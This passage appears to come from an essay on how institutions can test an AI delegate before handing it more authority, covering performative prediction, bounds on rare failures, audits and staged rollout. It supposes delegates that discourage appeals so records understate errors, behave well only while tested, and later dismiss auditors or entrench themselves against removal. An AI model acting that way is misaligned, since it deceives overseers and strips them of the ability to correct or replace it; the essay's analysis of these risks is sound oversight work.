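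*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) says that performative effects occur whenever a model makes a prediction about people. Their size varies widely. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured a large one with a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results for more than 80 people over about 57,000 searches. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%. A search engine that learned from clicks would therefore learn partly from its own earlier rankings.

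*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants and finds that people present themselves as more analytical when they expect an AI to assess them. In one experiment, participants rated their analytical approach to a task at 6.00 out of 7 for an AI assessor and 5.59 for a human one. The shift is modest and mostly self-reported, but if an employer trained a hiring system on applications written for human readers, those applicants would have behaved slightly differently from applicants who expect an AI to assess them.

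The clearest evidence about scale comes from German gas stations, many of which adopted pricing software around 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in their pricing patterns. In areas with two stations, profit margins did not change when one station adopted the software, but rose by about 38% when both did. The software seems to have learned that undercutting a rival is unprofitable if the rival immediately matches the lower price. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) report in the journal version that margins in areas with three stations also rose only if all three adopted the software.

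Other feedback effects are weak. Liu and colleagues cite an observational study suggesting that Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts had little or no effect on students. Changed conversations also had little effect on OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4. So a reviewer has to measure the effect of feedback rather than assume it will ruin an estimate.

Deliberately varying actions can reveal effects that can't be seen in passive records. *Algometrics* (2026) proves, for a simple model of short-term feedback, that a forecaster can estimate its own influence if it varies its actions independently of conditions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) suggests creating toy situations in which an AI's prediction affects the result, and adding them to its training data. But an experiment has to vary the right unit. Randomizing individual gas stations would have missed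 the rise in margins, which only an experiment on whole local markets could detect. A delegate that runs a national payment system has only one unit, so it can't randomize across units.

### Failures too rare to appear

Even if the world stays the same, a clean record can't rule out rare disasters. Let p be the chance of a disaster in one decision. If n independent and representative decisions include none, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

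$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Suppose a delegate handled 1.3 million cases, as many as there were conversations in OpenAI's replay study, without a single disaster. The bound on its disaster rate is about 2.3 per million, so the record is compatible with about 2,300 disasters in a billion decisions. The true number may be zero, but lowering the bound to one in a billion would take 3 billion clean cases. If the clean cases came from people and the delegate is a quantilizer with q = 0.01, the bound on the delegate's rate is 100 times higher, or about 230,000 in a billion.

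Decisions are also rarely independent. Copies of one model share the same flaws, and a rare condition can trigger them all at once. A fund's delegate might make a million trades a year for ten years without a collapse. If collapses happen only in financial crises, the relevant count is ten years rather than 10 million trades, and the upper bound on the chance of collapse is 26% per year.

Testers can establish a much lower bound on the failure rate if they know which cases are dangerous. Suppose only one case in 100,000 could lead to disaster, and testers can recreate such cases. If the delegate passes 30,000 of them, the bound on its failure rate in dangerous cases is one in 10,000, and the bound across all cases is one in a billion. The calculation assumes that the testers have thought of every kind of dangerous case and know how common these cases are, and that the delegate acts in the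 tests as it would in reality.

### Records that the delegate can influence

Court clerks, not the bail algorithm, recorded who missed a hearing. But a delegate with wide authority may answer the complaints, write the incident reports and decide what to measure. Suppose human officials at a benefits agency wrongly refuse 4% of claims, and everyone wrongly refused appeals. A new delegate wrongly refuses 6%, but explains its refusals so persuasively that only a third of those people appeal. The files show an error rate of 2%, so a reviewer would conclude that the rate had fallen from 4% to 2%, when it had risen to 6%.

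If training rewards a low number of appeals, a delegate can do as well by discouraging appeals as by deciding correctly, even if it has no intent to deceive. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents whose recorded reward can differ from the true one. One of its proposals is a form of quantilization, but it leaves open how such an agent could set its own threshold.

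Even when accuracy is measured honestly, rewarding it can also reward influence over the outcome. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, a forecast pushes the outcome toward itself. A forecast of 75% could make the true chance 75%, while a forecast of 83% raises it only to 77%. The 83% forecast is wrong about the chance, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because it makes the outcome more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error this way "steering," as opposed to learning.

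Independent audits are the best answer to altered records. If auditors investigate 1,000 random claims at the benefits agency, they can estimate the 6% error rate to within about 1.5 points, which is enough to show that the 2% figure is false. The delegate must not know in advance which claims the auditors will pick, and the auditors must be able to recognize a wrong decision, which becomes harder as the delegate's reasoning goes beyond theirs.

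An audit can also come too early. In the German gas market, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, so a review at six months would have found no increase.

A delegate may behave differently after the review than during it. Replayed conversations make a test harder to recognize, but *Embedded Agency* points out that an adversarial system would wait until testing was over before it manipulated anything. If a trustworthy delegate and a patient adversary would both behave perfectly during the test, good behavior doesn't help the reviewer tell them apart. A reviewer who initially saw a 5% chance that the delegate was such an adversary should still see a 5% chance after a million clean cases. Those cases are good evidence that the delegate isn't careless, because a careless system can't hold back its mistakes until testing ends.

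### Extending authority in stages

Nobody has to justify the whole transfer of authority with one estimate from old records. An institution can proceed in stages:

1. It uses existing records to reject poor candidates, and publishes a forecast of specific outcomes with a margin of error.
2. It gives the delegate a small random share of cases, in which people can still reverse the decisions.
3. Independent staff record the outcomes of both groups for long enough to catch slow harms.
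4. It publishes the results next to the forecast, and extends the delegate's authority only if they are acceptable and the forecast held up.
5. It uses the new records for the next forecast.

This is the strongest case for the method because, unlike the old log, each stage records outcomes for the delegate's new actions and uses random assignment, which keeps hidden information from biasing the comparison with people. Suppose each stage lets an action become at most ten times as likely as in the stage before. Something people did once in a million cases could become routine after six stages. The bound on hidden harm would also grow tenfold at each stage, to a million times the original, so the caps alone offer little protection. A stage should become the new trusted distribution only after its own outcomes have been checked and harm has stayed low.

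Small steps also limit how much conditions can change in response to a new rule. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an upper bound on the new rule's risk, equal to its estimated risk under the conditions of a rule already in use plus an amount proportional to the distance between the two rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this feedback can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate for each percentage point of cases the delegate takes over. Going from 1% of cases to 5% then adds at most 0.4 points, while going straight to 100% could add up to 9.9.

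Reviewers should carry uncertainty forward from stage to stage. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates a school system in which each new model changes students' results, which in turn changes the data for the next model. Treating each round separately gave confidence regions that were slightly too small and contained the true values less often.

Staging compares the delegate with the people it would replace, which is a fairer standard than perfection. In the mid-Atlantic city, an estimated 90% of judges did worse than a simple algorithm, so refusing a better delegate also harms people. Public forecasts also let outsiders judge the forecaster. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.4 included an impressive prediction about lying, but on average its forecasts scored no better than assuming no change. An institution that had compared dozens of its forecasts with outcomes would know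 how much margin to add to the next one.

### What small powers leave untested

When a delegate handles 1% of cases, others still decide the rest, so its results can be a misleading guide to full adoption. In the gas station example, a trial at one station in each pair would have found no effect on margins, and a reviewer who assumed that effects grow in proportion to use would have wrongly predicted none at full adoption. The bound for small steps fails in the same way if the allowance comes from early stages and the effect appears only when most decision-makers use the same system.

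Some situations also exist only for a powerful delegate. A system that sorts insurance claims can't dismiss its auditors, make itself too costly to replace, or move enough money to cause a bank run. The early records contain no such situations, so reweighting them can't help. The 3/n bound doesn't help either, because cases handled with small powers aren't representative of cases handled with large ones.

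Testers can simulate giving a delegate large powers, but a delegate more capable than its testers may notice that the powers are simulated. Once the powers are real, the delegate has to know about them to use them. An adversarial delegate that was waiting for real powers would have behaved well at every earlier stage.

Staging also depends on being able to go back. If a trial with 5% of cases goes badly, people can take those cases back. But once the delegate has made nearly all the decisions for years, few people may still have the skill to replace it, and if it also controls the budget or the records, they may not be able to remove it. A review could then find a serious problem that nobody can correct. Evidence from earlier stages can support a further step that people can still reverse, but an irreversible step would require other grounds for trust, such as an understanding of how the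 delegate reaches its decisions.

An institution can preserve some ability to return to human decision-making by permanently leaving a random share of cases with people. This keeps their skills in use and gives reviewers a comparison group. But those people would be working in a world the delegate had shaped, so reviewers could not learn from their results how things would have gone without it.
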